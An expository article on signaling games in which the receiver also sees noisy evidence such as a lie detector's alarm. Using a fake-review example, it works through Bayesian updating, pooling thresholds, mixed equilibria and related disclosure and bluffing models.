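# Signaling games with evidence: what happens when the receiver also sees noisy clues about the sender

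## The game and how the receiver updates

A signaling game is a game-theoretic model of communication between two players who have different information. The sender privately learns a fact and then chooses a message. The receiver sees the message but not the fact, and takes an action that affects them both. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives several applications. A worker gets a degree so that employers will think she is capable. The owner of a private firm keeps some of the stock so that investors will think the firm is valuable. A central bank is tougher on inflation today than it needs to be so that markets will expect it to be tough later.

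In a signaling game with evidence, the receiver sees both the sender's signal and a clue before he acts. The sender does not fully control the clue, which might be a lie detector reading, an exam grade or a leaked document. It is usually noisy, meaning that it is right more often than wrong but not conclusive. How much difference it makes depends on what the receiver believed beforehand, what he stands to lose and how the sender adapts.

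### A review that may be fake

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, illustrate the game with an online review. A pair of headphones is either good or bad. The reviewer knows which, and this private information is her type. Her message either praises or criticizes the headphones. A shopper reads the review and decides whether to buy. Chance determines the type before anyone moves, and both players know the odds. If one in ten such products is bad, the shopper starts with a prior of 10% for "bad". Each player has a numerical payoff for every combination of type, message and action. The shopper's payoffs are higher when he buys good headphones and avoids bad ones.

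A seller who reviews their own product under a false name wants a sale whatever the quality. Pawlick and colleagues assume a sharper conflict, in which the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong. She gains when he buys a bad product and also when he passes up a good one. Few reviewers have exactly these incentives, though a firm that sells the bad headphones and competes with the good ones comes close. The assumption suits deception in network security, the application they work out.

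Both versions are cheap-talk games, meaning that payoffs depend on the sender's type and the receiver's action but not on the message. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) contrasts this with the signaling that the economist Michael Spence studied, where the message itself affects payoffs. A degree is a signal of Spence's kind because earning it takes effort, usually less for abler students. A five-star rating is closer to cheap talk, since posting it takes the same few seconds whether it is true or false.

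To predict play, game theorists look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the receiver. Strategies may involve chance, so a reviewer of bad headphones might praise them 60% of the time and pan them otherwise. For signaling games, Wolitzky's definition comes down to this:

- Each type of sender sends only messages that pay her best, given how the receiver responds.
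- After every message, the receiver takes an action that is best for him under some belief about the type.
- After any message that somebody sends in the equilibrium, that belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives.

Messages that nobody sends are the awkward part. If every reviewer writes praise, a pan never occurs, and Bayes' rule would have the shopper divide zero by zero. He may believe anything at all should a pan turn up. This off-path belief still matters, because it decides whether a reviewer would gain by writing one. Since many beliefs will do, signaling games often have many equilibria, and theorists use refinements to discard those that rest on implausible beliefs. The best known, the intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps, has the receiver rule out any type who would be bound to lose by sending the surprising message, whatever sensible response it drew. (Some papers use sequential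 equilibrium, which in general puts stricter demands on beliefs. Here it makes no difference: as *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of such a two-period game is also sequential.)

Equilibria come in three kinds. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the shopper learns nothing from the review. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the review tells him the product's type. In a partially separating equilibrium, types share some messages but send them at different rates. For example, if good products always get praise and bad ones get it half the time, praise makes the shopper more confident that a product is good but doesn't prove it.

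Pawlick and colleagues note that a sender who always wants the receiver to be wrong never separates, meaning that the sender's messages never fully reveal the sender's type. If praise always meant that the headphones were good, the shopper would buy whenever the reviewer praised them, and a reviewer who had been criticizing bad headphones would start to praise them.

### The two-step update

*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) adds a step between the sender's message and the receiver's action. After a sender of type θ sends message m, the receiver sees evidence e with probability λ(e | θ, m). The evidence is either an alarm or no alarm. The probability of an alarm is β (the true-positive rate) when the message is false, meaning that it doesn't match the type, and α (the false-positive rate) when the message is true. In other models, the evidence is a grade whose probability depends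 only on the type.

The detector may be software, such as a filter that flags suspicious reviews, or it may represent the signs people give off when they lie. Pawlick and colleagues treat both readings as equally valid. Both players know λ. This is a strong assumption, since a website that screens its reviews has good reason to keep the error rates secret. It matters a lot because the sender takes the detector into account when choosing a message.

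The receiver updates first on the message. Write p(θ) for the prior and σ(m | θ) for the probability that type θ sends message m. Then

μ(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) p(θ) / Σ σ(m | θ′) p(θ′)

where the sum runs over all types θ′. He treats the result as a new starting point and updates again on the evidence:

μ(θ | m, e) = λ(e | θ, m) μ(θ | m) / Σ λ(e | θ′, m) μ(θ′ | m)

Odds make the arithmetic easier. With two types, good and bad,

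posterior odds of bad = prior odds of bad × σ(m | bad)/σ(m | good) × λ(e | bad, m)/λ(e | good, m)

The two fractions are likelihood ratios. They measure how many times more probable the message, or the evidence, is when the product is bad than when it is good. In a pooling equilibrium the message's ratio is one, so only the evidence changes the receiver's odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of "bad" by β/α after praise, but by α/β after a pan, because a pan is a lie only when the headphones are good.

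The two papers differ on how the receiver updates after a message that no sender type sends in equilibrium. Pawlick and Zhu let him hold any belief after the message, but he must then apply Bayes' rule to the evidence. The 2018 definition also leaves his belief after the evidence unrestricted. This difference does not matter for pooling equilibria. If the unexpected message makes the receiver certain of one type, he stays certain after any evidence that type could have produced, so even the stricter rule can support a response that ignores the evidence.

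### When an alarm changes the decision

Suppose the shopper gains G by buying good headphones and loses L by buying bad ones, compared with walking away. If he believes the headphones are bad with probability μ, buying is worth (1 − μ)G − μL to him, so he buys as long as μ is below G/(G + L), a threshold that depends only on his stakes. Pawlick and colleagues obtain the same ratio for their binary game, with the benefits of guessing each type correctly in place of G and L.

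Suppose the stakes are equal, so the threshold is 50%. Suppose also that every reviewer writes praise, so the chance that a review is false equals the share of bad products. An alarm sounds for 80% of false reviews and 20% of true ones.

| Prior that the review is false | Evidence | How often it occurs | Posterior that the review is false | The shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Alarm | 26% | 31% | buys |
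| 10% | No alarm | 74% | 3% | buys |
| 30% | Alarm | 38% | 63% | walks away |
| 30% | No alarm | 62% | 10% | buys |

In odds, an alarm turns 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, and 3 to 7 into 12 to 7. With the 10% prior the shopper ignores the alarm even though he has taken it into account. His suspicion triples and he buys anyway. Out of 100 reviews in that market the detector flags 26, and 18 of those are true, simply because there are so few false ones to catch. (The numbers also pass a check that any correct update must pass. As *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* recalls, nobody can expect in advance that new information will push beliefs in a particular direction. With the 30% prior, the two posteriors weighted by how often they occur average out at 30%.)

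This detector changes the shopper's decision only if his prior lies between 20% and 80%. With a lower prior, an alarm does not put him off, and with a higher one, he distrusts praise even when the detector stays quiet. Pawlick and colleagues therefore solve their game separately for five ranges of the prior. These limits depend on the stakes. If the shopper would lose three times as much from bad headphones as he would gain from good ones, the threshold drops to 25%, and the 31% that did not stop him from buying before now does.

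Evidence is useless to the receiver in any of these cases:

- *The likelihood ratio is one.* If β equals α, alarms sound as often for the truth as for lies, and beliefs stay where they were. Unaided readers of fake reviews are not far from this. Pawlick and Zhu cite an experiment in which two of three human judges did not do significantly better than chance.
- *No result crosses the threshold.* Beliefs move, but the receiver does the same thing whatever he sees, as with the 10% prior.
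- *The message has already revealed the type.* The odds are then zero or infinite, and multiplying them changes nothing. This takes a separating equilibrium, so it cannot happen with a sender who always wants the receiver to be wrong.

Evidence is decisive when it is impossible under one of the types. If α is zero, an alarm proves a lie, and if β is one, a quiet detector proves the truth. In both cases the prior doesn't affect the conclusion, provided it was not already certain. But a detector that can produce decisive evidence may not always do so. One with no false alarms that catches 80% of lies stays quiet for the other 20%, so its silence only lowers a 30% prior probability of a lie to 8%. The receiver is certain to learn the type only when α is zero and β is one. Pawlick and Zhu point out that the game then becomes one of complete information.

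All this arithmetic takes the reviewers' behavior as given. Suppose instead that 30% of the products are bad and that reviewers pan half of the bad ones. Praise then lowers the chance that a product is bad from 30% to 18%. An alarm raises it only to 46%, so the shopper still buys. In the same market, the same alarm stopped the sale when reviewers praised every bad product.

Whether reviewers would change in that way depends on what they want and on how the shopper responds to alarms. His best response depends in turn on what they do, so the problem needs a game and not just Bayes' rule. Pawlick and colleagues find a range of priors in which pooling is not an equilibrium because the sender would deviate from it. For example, suppose the detector sounds more readily, catching 80% of lies (β) and flagging 30% of truthful reviews (α). The shopper believes the review when the detector is quiet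 and believes the opposite when it sounds. If a reviewer who wants him to buy bad headphones praises them, the detector misses the lie 20% of the time, and he buys. If she truthfully pans them, a false alarm sounds 30% of the time, and he buys because he takes the pan for a lie. Since the truthful review gets him to buy more often, she stops writing praise.

### Evidence that the sender chooses to show

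An alarm of this kind is emitted, meaning that it reaches the shopper whether or not the reviewer wants it to. A large literature studies a different kind of evidence, hard proof that the sender holds and can either show or withhold. The names are easy to confuse, because *Evidence Games*, by Hart, Kremer and Perry, uses "evidence game" to mean a disclosure game, in which an informed agent decides which pieces of verifiable evidence to show to a principal, who then sets a reward.

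The two kinds differ most in what silence means. The receiver can interpret a detector's silence using α and β, but has to consider why a sender would stay silent. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, presents a widely used model, due to the accounting theorist Ronald Dye, in which the sender has proof of her quality with some probability and otherwise has none. Suppose the sender is a seller, quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers have proof. If proof were disclosed automatically, only sellers without proof would be silent, and a buyer would value them at 50. When sellers can choose, those with proof of low quality also stay silent. The buyer's valuation of a silent seller then falls until it equals the average quality of all silent sellers, which is about 41. Lipman reports that Shin, who applied this model to company news, found stock-price data more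 consistent with strategic disclosure than with automatic disclosure.

If every seller can prove her quality, low-quality sellers can't conceal theirs by staying silent. This is the unraveling argument, which Lipman traces to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. The best seller proves her quality rather than accept the price of an average one. The second-best seller is then the best of those who remain, so she does the same, and this continues until only the worst seller has no reason to offer proof. The buyer therefore learns every seller's quality.

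The argument works only if the seller gains from every small improvement in the buyer's belief. Lipman shows that it can fail when the buyer only decides whether to buy. Suppose the price is fixed at 40 and quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100. If no seller proves anything, the buyer expects an average quality of 50, so he buys and gains 10 on average. A seller whose quality is 90 could prove it, but she gains nothing by doing so because he already buys. A seller whose quality is 20 stays silent because proof would lose her the sale. They pool, even though neither could fake a proof. In another equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst of anyone silent, all sellers prove their quality, and he buys only above 40. He would gain 18 on average, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't favor this outcome over the first. The threshold rule applies here too, since a seller has no reason to show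 a proof that improves the buyer's belief without changing his decision.

*Disclosure and information transfer in signaling games* (2015) demonstrates that a pooling equilibrium is possible even with signals that no one can fake, and that deception is also possible in equilibrium. These results contradict an argument discussed in evolutionary theory, Frank's full disclosure principle, which holds that information must get through if physical constraints make bluffing impossible, as they may for some animal signals.

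Emitted and disclosed evidence can also occur in the same game. Harbaugh and To (2018), in *False Modesty*, show that senders may withhold verifiable good news when the receiver has a noisy private clue. Among senders with good news, the weakest gain most from disclosing it, so disclosure can look bad. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, and can then run others privately and disclose only the results she likes. If she could benefit from this selection and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments she can run, she does worse in every equilibrium than if she could commit fully in advance.

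The game with a detector lies between two older models. Sobel describes the extremes by the messages each type can send. In cheap talk every type can send every message, and when truth is compulsory each type can send only the true one. Pawlick and colleagues connect cheap talk to verifiable disclosure by varying the detector from random alarms to perfect detection. (Raising the penalty for lying from zero to infinity is another way to connect them.) Describing the perfect-detector case as verifiable disclosure is slightly imprecise, because disclosure can be voluntary. A seller in Lipman's games may say nothing, and a buyer who faces a fixed price may then never learn the quality. The reviewer in the binary game cannot stay silent, and with a perfect detector, praise plus an alarm reveals bad headphones as surely as a truthful bad review would. Perfect detection is therefore closer to compulsory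 truth than to a game where the sender can withhold proof.

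## A binary game with a lie detector: when both types send the same message

Most detectors fall between random alarms and perfect detection. Pawlick and colleagues analyze these detectors in a game with two types, two messages, two detector readings and two actions. If the prior makes one type much more likely than the other, there is an equilibrium in which both types send the same message and the receiver ignores the detector. If the types are closer to equally likely, this is no longer an equilibrium for almost any detector.

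### The assumptions

Types, messages and actions all take the values 0 and 1. In the headphone market, 1 stands for a good pair, for praise and for buying, and 0 for a bad pair, for a pan and for walking away. The detector's true-positive rate β and false-positive rate α are the same for both types, and β is at least as large as α. (A detector that sounded more often for the truth would work just as well with its labels swapped.)

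Pawlick and colleagues make five assumptions about payoffs. One is that messages are free, so that neither player's payoff u depends on m. The other four set the players against each other for each type. With type, message and action in that order inside the brackets, they are:

- for the receiver, u(0, m, 0) > u(0, m, 1) and u(1, m, 1) > u(1, m, 0)
- for the sender, u(0, m, 1) > u(0, m, 0) and u(1, m, 0) > u(1, m, 1)

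The receiver wants his action to match the type, and the sender wants it not to. The game need not be zero-sum, because a mistake that hurts the shopper a lot may benefit the reviewer only a little.

The size of the receiver's stakes affects which equilibria exist. He gains Δ₀ by walking away from bad headphones instead of buying them, and Δ₁ by buying good ones instead of walking away. The size of the sender's stakes has no effect, because there are only two actions and each type of sender wants him to take the wrong one. She picks whichever message makes that more likely, however much it is worth to her.

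### Why the types never separate

If reviewers always told the truth, a reviewer of bad headphones would gain by praising them, despite the imperfect detector. The shopper would expect only honest reviews, so he would dismiss any alarm as false and buy anyway. If reviewers always lied, he would do the opposite of what they recommended, so any of them could fool him by telling the truth.

Pawlick and colleagues omit the proof because they consider it straightforward. The result holds for every imperfect detector. If α is zero, an alarm can't be false, so the shopper may heed one even where he expected only honest reviews. But as long as the detector misses some lies, a reviewer of bad headphones prefers a small chance of fooling him to none. With a perfect detector, she can't fool him whatever she writes. Pawlick and Zhu show that any sender strategy can then be part of an equilibrium, including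 telling the truth.

### Four thresholds and five ranges

Without a detector, pooling is always possible. The shopper ignores the review and buys if the chance of good headphones exceeds Δ₀/(Δ₀ + Δ₁), so reviewers have no reason to send different messages and can all praise or all pan the headphones. In *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security*, Pawlick and Zhu (2017) compare this game with the one that has a detector and find that the detector removes some of these pooling equilibria.

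The lie detector's alarms carry information even when both types send the same message. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, make the same point about a related model, where a sender who always sends the same message still reveals information, and the amount depends on which message she chose.

Pawlick and colleagues illustrate their results with a detector that catches 90% of lies (β) and flags 30% of true messages (α). The receiver's stakes, which come from an application to network defense, are 15 for type 0 and 22 for type 1. A shopper with these stakes buys when the chance of good headphones is above 15/37 (about 41%), or odds of 15 to 22.

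To find out when the detector changes his mind, multiply the prior odds of good headphones by the likelihood ratio of what he sees. If that ratio is L, he buys when the prior chance of good headphones is above

Δ₀ / (Δ₀ + L × Δ₁)

When everyone sends the same message, L can take four values.

| Everyone writes | Detector | Likelihood ratio for "good" | He buys if the prior for "good" is above |
|---|---|---|---|
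| Praise | No alarm | 0.7/0.1 = 7 | 8.9% |
| A pan | Alarm | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 18.5% |
| Praise | Alarm | 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 | 67.2% |
| A pan | No alarm | 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 | 82.7% |

Silence is stronger evidence than an alarm here because the detector is aggressive (β exceeds 1 − α). Silence changes the odds by a factor of seven, and an alarm by a factor of only three. The detector misses few lies, so silence is strong evidence of the truth, but it also sounds often enough for truthful messages that an alarm is weak evidence of a lie. For a conservative detector, alarms are the stronger evidence.

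The four thresholds divide the priors into five ranges, to which Pawlick and colleagues give the names in the second column.

| Prior for "good" | Range | If everyone pans, he buys | If everyone praises, he buys | Pooling equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8.9% | Zero-dominant | never | never | on either message |
| 8.9% to 18.5% | Zero-heavy | never | only if there is no alarm | on the pan |
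| 18.5% to 67.2% | Middle | only after an alarm | only if there is no alarm | none |
| 67.2% to 82.7% | One-heavy | only after an alarm | always | on praise |
| Above 82.7% | One-dominant | always | always | on either message |

The last column follows the rule that both types can pool on a message only if the detector's result would not change how the receiver responds to that message.

As the detector gets worse, all four likelihood ratios approach one and the thresholds approach 41%. Once the thresholds reach 41%, only the dominant ranges remain and the game becomes ordinary cheap talk. Higher stakes for type 0 raise all the thresholds, because the shopper then needs more persuading to buy.

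### The dominant ranges

Suppose 5% of headphones are good. In a market where everyone praises their headphones, the best news the shopper can get is praise without an alarm, which raises the chance that a pair is good to 27%. That is well below the 41% he needs, so he won't buy, whatever the message and whether or not the alarm sounds.

Both kinds of pooling are equilibria here, and neither needs strange beliefs. If every reviewer is expected to praise and one pans instead, the shopper can keep his 5% prior and update on the detector as usual. He still walks away, so the reviewer gains nothing by panning.

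The dominant ranges exist only because the detector can make both kinds of error. If α were zero or β were one, some readings would be conclusive and would outweigh any prior short of certainty.

### The heavy ranges

At a prior of 15%, the choice of message starts to affect whether the shopper buys. If everyone pans the headphones, an alarm raises the chance that they are good to 35% and silence lowers it to 2%. Both are below 41%, so the shopper always walks away. If everyone praises them, an alarm lowers the chance to 6%, but silence raises it to 55%, so he buys when there is no alarm.

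Pooling on the pan is therefore an equilibrium, and a detector that catches 90% of lies has no effect on what anyone does. The shopper has good reason to ignore its alarms. Out of 100 pairs, 15 are good and 85 are bad. On average, the detector flags 13.5 of the false pans, but also 25.5 of the true ones. If he bought after every alarm, he would gain 13.5 × 22 = 297 from good headphones and lose 25.5 × 15 = 382.5 from bad ones. He does better to buy none of them, even though this means that reviewers of good headphones always fool him.

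Reviewers of bad headphones never fool the shopper in this equilibrium, so they would switch to praise if it would get him to buy. The equilibrium therefore lasts only if he would not buy after seeing praise, even when the detector stays silent. If praise left his 15% prior unchanged, the detector's silence would raise it to 55% and he would buy. Praise itself must therefore lower his estimate of the chance that the headphones are good from 15% to below 8.9%, before he considers the detector.

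This off-path belief may look contrived, but there is a reasonable case for it. A reviewer of good headphones already gets what she wants, since he always walks away. Only a reviewer of bad ones could gain by writing praise, so it makes sense for him to suspect her. A refinement such as the intuitive criterion will never rule her out. (In cheap talk without a detector, refinements of this kind do not eliminate any equilibria at all, as *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* notes.)

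The equilibrium also changes little if a few reviewers are honest. Suppose 1% of reviewers always tell the truth, so some good headphones get praise. If the other reviewers praise about 2% of the bad pairs, the shopper again has too little reason to buy after praise. The other reviewers lose nothing by doing this, because the shopper doesn't buy bad headphones whatever they write.

The upper heavy range works the same way with the messages reversed. If 75% of headphones are good and everyone praises them, an alarm lowers the chance that a pair is good to 50%, and the buyer still buys. If everyone panned them, silence from the detector would lower that chance to 30%, and he wouldn't buy.

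With this detector, everyone pans when most headphones are bad and everyone praises when most are good. Most messages are true, so Pawlick and colleagues call this a truth-telling convention. A conservative detector, such as one that catches only 70% of lies but flags only 10% of true messages, produces the opposite. An alarm now changes the odds by a factor of seven and silence by a factor of three, so the four thresholds are the same as before. But at a prior of 15%, an alarm after a pan would now raise the chance of good headphones to 55%, which rules out pooling on the pan. If everyone praises, silence raises it only to 35%. In the equilibrium that survives, everyone praises headphones that are mostly bad, and the shopper never believes them. Pawlick and colleagues call this a falsification convention.

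These names fit when the receiver's stakes are roughly equal. If avoiding bad headphones mattered ten times as much to the shopper as finding good ones, the lower heavy range for the aggressive detector would run from 59% to 77%. Everyone would then call the headphones bad even though most were good, so most messages under a "truth-telling" convention would be lies.

People who judge by face and voice seem to be conservative detectors. *Detection Biases in Bluffing* (Holm, 2004) cites a review of some 40 psychological studies in which judges recognized 67% of truths but only 44% of lies. Part of the gap arises because people tend to assume others are truthful. These rates make β 0.44 and α 0.33, so the evidence is weak. With equal stakes, the middle range would run only from about 46% to 54%, and for priors below 43% or above 57%, the judge's impression would not change the decision.

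### Why pooling fails in the middle range

In the middle range, the detector affects the shopper's decision whichever message everyone sends. He believes the review if the detector stays quiet and believes the opposite if it goes off. A true review therefore fools him with probability α and a false one with probability 1 − β.

Suppose that everyone pans. Reviewers of bad headphones are telling the truth and fool him with probability α. Reviewers of good ones are lying and fool him with probability 1 − β. For this to be an equilibrium, neither may gain by switching to praise. That depends on how the shopper would respond to praise, and since he never sees any, his beliefs about it are unrestricted. Leaving aside random responses, he could follow any of four rules:

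- *He buys after praise, whatever the detector does.* A reviewer of bad headphones can then fool him every time by praising them, so she switches.
- *He walks away after praise, whatever the detector does.* A reviewer of good headphones can then fool him every time, so she switches.
- *He buys after praise only if there is an alarm.* A reviewer of bad headphones who switches fools him with probability β instead of α. A reviewer of good ones fools him with probability 1 − α instead of 1 − β. Both gain, because β is larger than α.
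- *He buys after praise only if there is no alarm.* A reviewer of bad headphones who switches goes from the truth to a lie, and her chance of fooling him goes from α to 1 − β. A reviewer of good ones goes from a lie to the truth, and her chance goes from 1 − β to α. One of them gains unless the two numbers are equal.

The last rule is the natural one, since the shopper treats praise just as he treats pans. Which reviewer switches depends on the detector. With the aggressive detector, a lie fools the shopper 10% of the time and the truth fools him 30%, so the reviewer of good headphones stops lying and hopes for a false alarm. With the conservative detector, which catches 70% of lies and flags 10% of truths, a lie fools him 30% of the time and the truth 10%. The reviewer of bad headphones then stops telling the truth and praises them, because the detector probably won't catch lies often enough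 to make honesty the better choice.

If both types praise instead, the same argument applies with the types exchanged. Whichever message they pool on, the sender for whom it is false deviates under an aggressive detector, and the sender for whom it is true deviates under a conservative one.

Pawlick and colleagues check only these four rules, but the shopper could also respond at random. Suppose he buys with probability x after praise without an alarm and with probability y after praise with one. With the 90% and 30% detector, a reviewer of bad headphones keeps panning them only if

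0.1x + 0.9y ≤ 0.3

and a reviewer of good headphones keeps panning them only if

0.7x + 0.3y ≥ 0.9

Even if x is 1, the first condition limits y to about 0.22, and the left side of the second condition is then only 0.77. A smaller x lowers it further. The same algebra works for every detector where β differs from 1 − α. The two types also can't both choose randomly between praise and pans at the same rate, because each type would have one message that fooled the shopper more often and would always send that one.

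The exception is a detector with β = 1 − α, which makes both kinds of error equally often. The truth and a lie then fool the shopper with the same probability, so no one has a reason to switch. The detector in the earlier example, which caught 80% of lies and flagged 20% of truths, meets this condition. Pooling on praise in that market can be an equilibrium even when an alarm stops the sale. With such a detector, the thresholds also coincide in pairs, so the heavy ranges disappear.

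*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) notes that conventional signaling games of deception have no such gap, since they allow pooling at every prior. Pawlick and Zhu had already found the gap computationally in 2015. They tried three imperfect detectors, with type 1 making up 10%, 40% and 80% of cases, and at 40% they found no equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. The thresholds explain this result, because 40% falls in the middle range for all three detectors, while 10% and 80% fall outside it.

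Holm had reached a similar conclusion in a simpler bluffing game. The sender states which of two equally likely states has occurred, and the receiver guesses whether the statement is true. The receiver gets proof with probability π if the statement is true and σ if it is false. Without these signals there are infinitely many equilibria, including pooling equilibria. Holm proves that pooling disappears whenever π and σ differ. If truths are easier to recognize than lies, for instance, a statement without proof is more likely to be a lie, so the receiver will call it a lie and the sender will adjust. Pawlick and colleagues' condition is a close counterpart for noisy signals, because β is the rate at which the detector catches lies and 1 − α is the rate at which it clears truths.

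Holm's *Truth and lie detection in bluffing* (2010) extends the result to unequal priors and payoffs. Detection still always shrinks the set of equilibria, but it guarantees a unique one only if the signals are frequent enough. This is broadly what we would expect from the five ranges, since a weak detector leaves most priors outside the middle range.

What replaces pooling there is an equilibrium in which both players randomize.

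### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption for the middle range is that the sender wants the receiver to be wrong about both types. Suppose instead that the seller wants a sale whatever the quality, and that half the headphones are good. Every seller praises, and the shopper buys unless the aggressive detector sounds, so good headphones sell 70% of the time and bad ones 10%. If the shopper would take a pan as proof of bad headphones, no seller writes one, because it would lose him the sale. Pooling is an equilibrium again, and the shopper makes full use of the detector. This case is probably more realistic for fake reviews by sellers. Detection can have an even larger effect when interests partly coincide. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that the sender may then reveal everything, even if the receiver detects fewer than half of all lies.

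Only the positive results depend on the freedom to choose off-path beliefs. Pooling in the heavy ranges requires the shopper to distrust a message he never sees. In the middle range, this freedom makes the negative result stronger, because no belief about the unsent message can sustain pooling. Other models of lie detection depend more heavily on off-path beliefs. Min and Ederer note that the political economists Dziuda and Salas, who study cheap talk with detectable lies, need two assumptions about these beliefs to get a single informative equilibrium.

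Having only two types and two messages is a more serious restriction. Every message is then either true or a lie, so a sender cannot be vague or exaggerate a little. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* has many types and a receiver who must pay to inspect a claim. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, the middle types make a vague claim that he never inspects. Min and Ederer find that adding types or messages to their own model makes both players' payoffs independent of the detector. Unlike the sender in Pawlick and colleagues' model, however, theirs always wants the same action and commits to her strategy in advance.

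Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which the type is a number and lying has a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to exceed the truth by b, and k measures how much she minds lying. Over the lower part of the scale, she exaggerates by an amount that rises toward b/k. The receiver knows this and works out the true number, so the types separate even though every report above the lowest is false. This pattern can't continue to the top of the scale, because the highest types have no larger number left to report. Pawlick and colleagues suggest that one could apply the binary model to such problems by sorting types and messages into two groups. This would hide exaggerations that stay within a group.

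Finally, the argument requires the sender to know the detector's error rates, or at least which kind of error is more common. Suppose a reviewer believes that the 90% detector flags 5% of true reviews, when it really flags 30%. She will think she has a 10% chance of fooling the shopper by lying and only a 5% chance by telling the truth, when the truth would actually fool him 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues relax this assumption in their version with numerical types, where only the receiver knows how accurate his investigations are.

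Holm also argues that the detector need not exist, as long as the sender believes in it. He imagines a captured officer who knows which of two towns his army will attack. His captors convince him that they have a machine that catches nearly every lie, and that they trust it. He expects that if he names the right town, the machine won't flag a lie and they will believe him, so in equilibrium he usually lies and hopes that the machine misses it. The captors can then defend the town he did not name, even if the machine is an empty box. But if the officer realizes that the machine is fake, he can name the right town and they will defend the wrong one.

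## The middle range: mixed strategies and the choice of detector

Pawlick and colleagues show that the middle range has an equilibrium in which both types use both messages, but at different rates, and the receiver responds at random to some combinations of message and evidence. In this range, no equilibrium has the two types always sending the same message or always sending different ones.

Some reviewers of good headphones can praise them while others pan them, so no individual reviewer has to toss a coin. This works as long as the proportions are right and the shopper can't tell which kind of reviewer he is reading.

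### How often reviewers praise

The aggressive detector catches 90% of lies (β) and flags 30% of true messages (α), so its silence is strong evidence and its alarms are weak evidence. In equilibrium, the shopper always believes a review when the detector is silent, but only sometimes believes it after an alarm. He is willing to mix after an alarm only if buying and walking away are worth the same to him.

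Let p be the prior for good headphones. The shopper's stakes are Δ₁ for good pairs and Δ₀ for bad ones, so define the stake-weighted odds

o = [p/(1 − p)] × (Δ₁/Δ₀)

He buys when these odds, updated on everything he has seen, are above one, and he is indifferent when they equal one. Let r be the share of good headphones that reviewers praise and q the share of bad ones. Indifference after an alarm then requires

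- after praise: o × (r/q) × (α/β) = 1
- after a pan: o × [(1 − r)/(1 − q)] × (β/α) = 1

The first condition gives r = βq/(αo). Putting this into the second and multiplying out leaves αβo − β²q = α² − α²q, and so

q = P(praise | bad) = α(βo − α)/(β² − α²)

r = P(praise | good) = β(βo − α)/[o(β² − α²)]

Both shares lie between 0 and 1 when o is in the middle range, between α/β and β/α. Both are 0 at the bottom of the range, where everyone pans, and rise to 1 at the top, where everyone praises. The mixed equilibrium therefore coincides with the neighboring pooling equilibrium at each end.

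With stakes of 15 for bad headphones and 22 for good ones, the shares change with the prior as follows.

| Prior for "good" | Good pairs that get praise | Bad pairs that get praise | All pairs that get praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 47% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 87% | 43% | 65% |
| 65% | 99% | 90% | 96% |

In every row, praise raises the shopper's belief that the headphones are good to 67.2%, and a pan lowers it to 18.5%. These beliefs are the two ends of the middle range, the points at which an alarm leaves him exactly undecided. When the prior changes, reviewers change how often they praise, but the shopper's belief after each kind of review stays the same.

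The proportions also tend to correct themselves. If too many reviewers praised bad headphones, the shopper would walk away whenever praise set off an alarm. Praising a bad pair would then fool him only 10% of the time, less often than panning it would, so reviewers would praise fewer bad pairs.

For a conservative detector, alarms are the strong evidence. The shopper always disbelieves a review that sets one off, and he wavers when the detector stays quiet. The indifference conditions therefore apply to silence, whose likelihood ratio is (1 − α)/(1 − β), and they give

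P(praise | bad) = (1 − α)[(1 − α) − (1 − β)o]/[(1 − α)² − (1 − β)²]

P(praise | good) = (1 − β)[(1 − α) − (1 − β)o]/(o[(1 − α)² − (1 − β)²])

When the prior is 28% and the detector catches 70% of lies and flags 10% of true messages, reviewers praise 91% of bad headphones and 53% of good ones.

The formulas here differ from those in the original theorems because Pawlick and colleagues misprint the sender's strategies. Their theorem for aggressive detectors has 1 − α and 1 − β where β and α belong, and their theorem for conservative detectors has the reverse error. Zhang and colleagues reprint both theorems unchanged. At a prior of 28%, the printed formula for the aggressive detector gives 77% praise for good headphones and 6% for bad ones. Praise followed by an alarm would then leave a 61% chance that the headphones were good, so the shopper would always buy. The equations in the paper's own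 appendix give 47% and 9%, which match the values Pawlick and colleagues report for this prior.

### How the shopper treats an alarm

The shopper's own mix has to keep the reviewers indifferent. Suppose he disbelieves a review with probability d after an alarm from the aggressive detector. A true review fools him if it sets off a false alarm and he acts on it, which happens with probability αd. A lie fools him unless the detector catches it and he acts on the alarm, which happens with probability 1 − βd. The two are equal when

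d = 1/(α + β)

For the 90% and 30% detector, d is 1/1.2, or 83%. If the alarm goes off, he buys 83% of the time after a pan and 17% of the time after praise.

The detector misses 10% of lies. It flags the other 90%, but the shopper ignores one alarm in six, so he believes another 15% of lies, or 25% in total. The detector also flags 30% of true reviews, and he acts on five in six of those alarms, so he wrongly rejects 25% of true reviews. He is therefore right 75% of the time, whether the headphones are good or bad and whatever the reviewer writes.

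He does better by ignoring some alarms. If he acted on every one, reviewers would all tell the truth and hope for a false alarm, and he would be right only 70% of the time.

Holm (2004), in *Biases in Bluffing*, proves that a receiver in a game of this kind must be right equally often about truths and lies. If the receiver did better on one, the sender would switch to the other. In the psychological studies mentioned earlier, judges recognized truths more often than lies. But the speakers in such studies usually follow instructions to lie or tell the truth, and their payoffs don't depend on what the judges conclude, so they have no reason to adjust until the two rates are equal.

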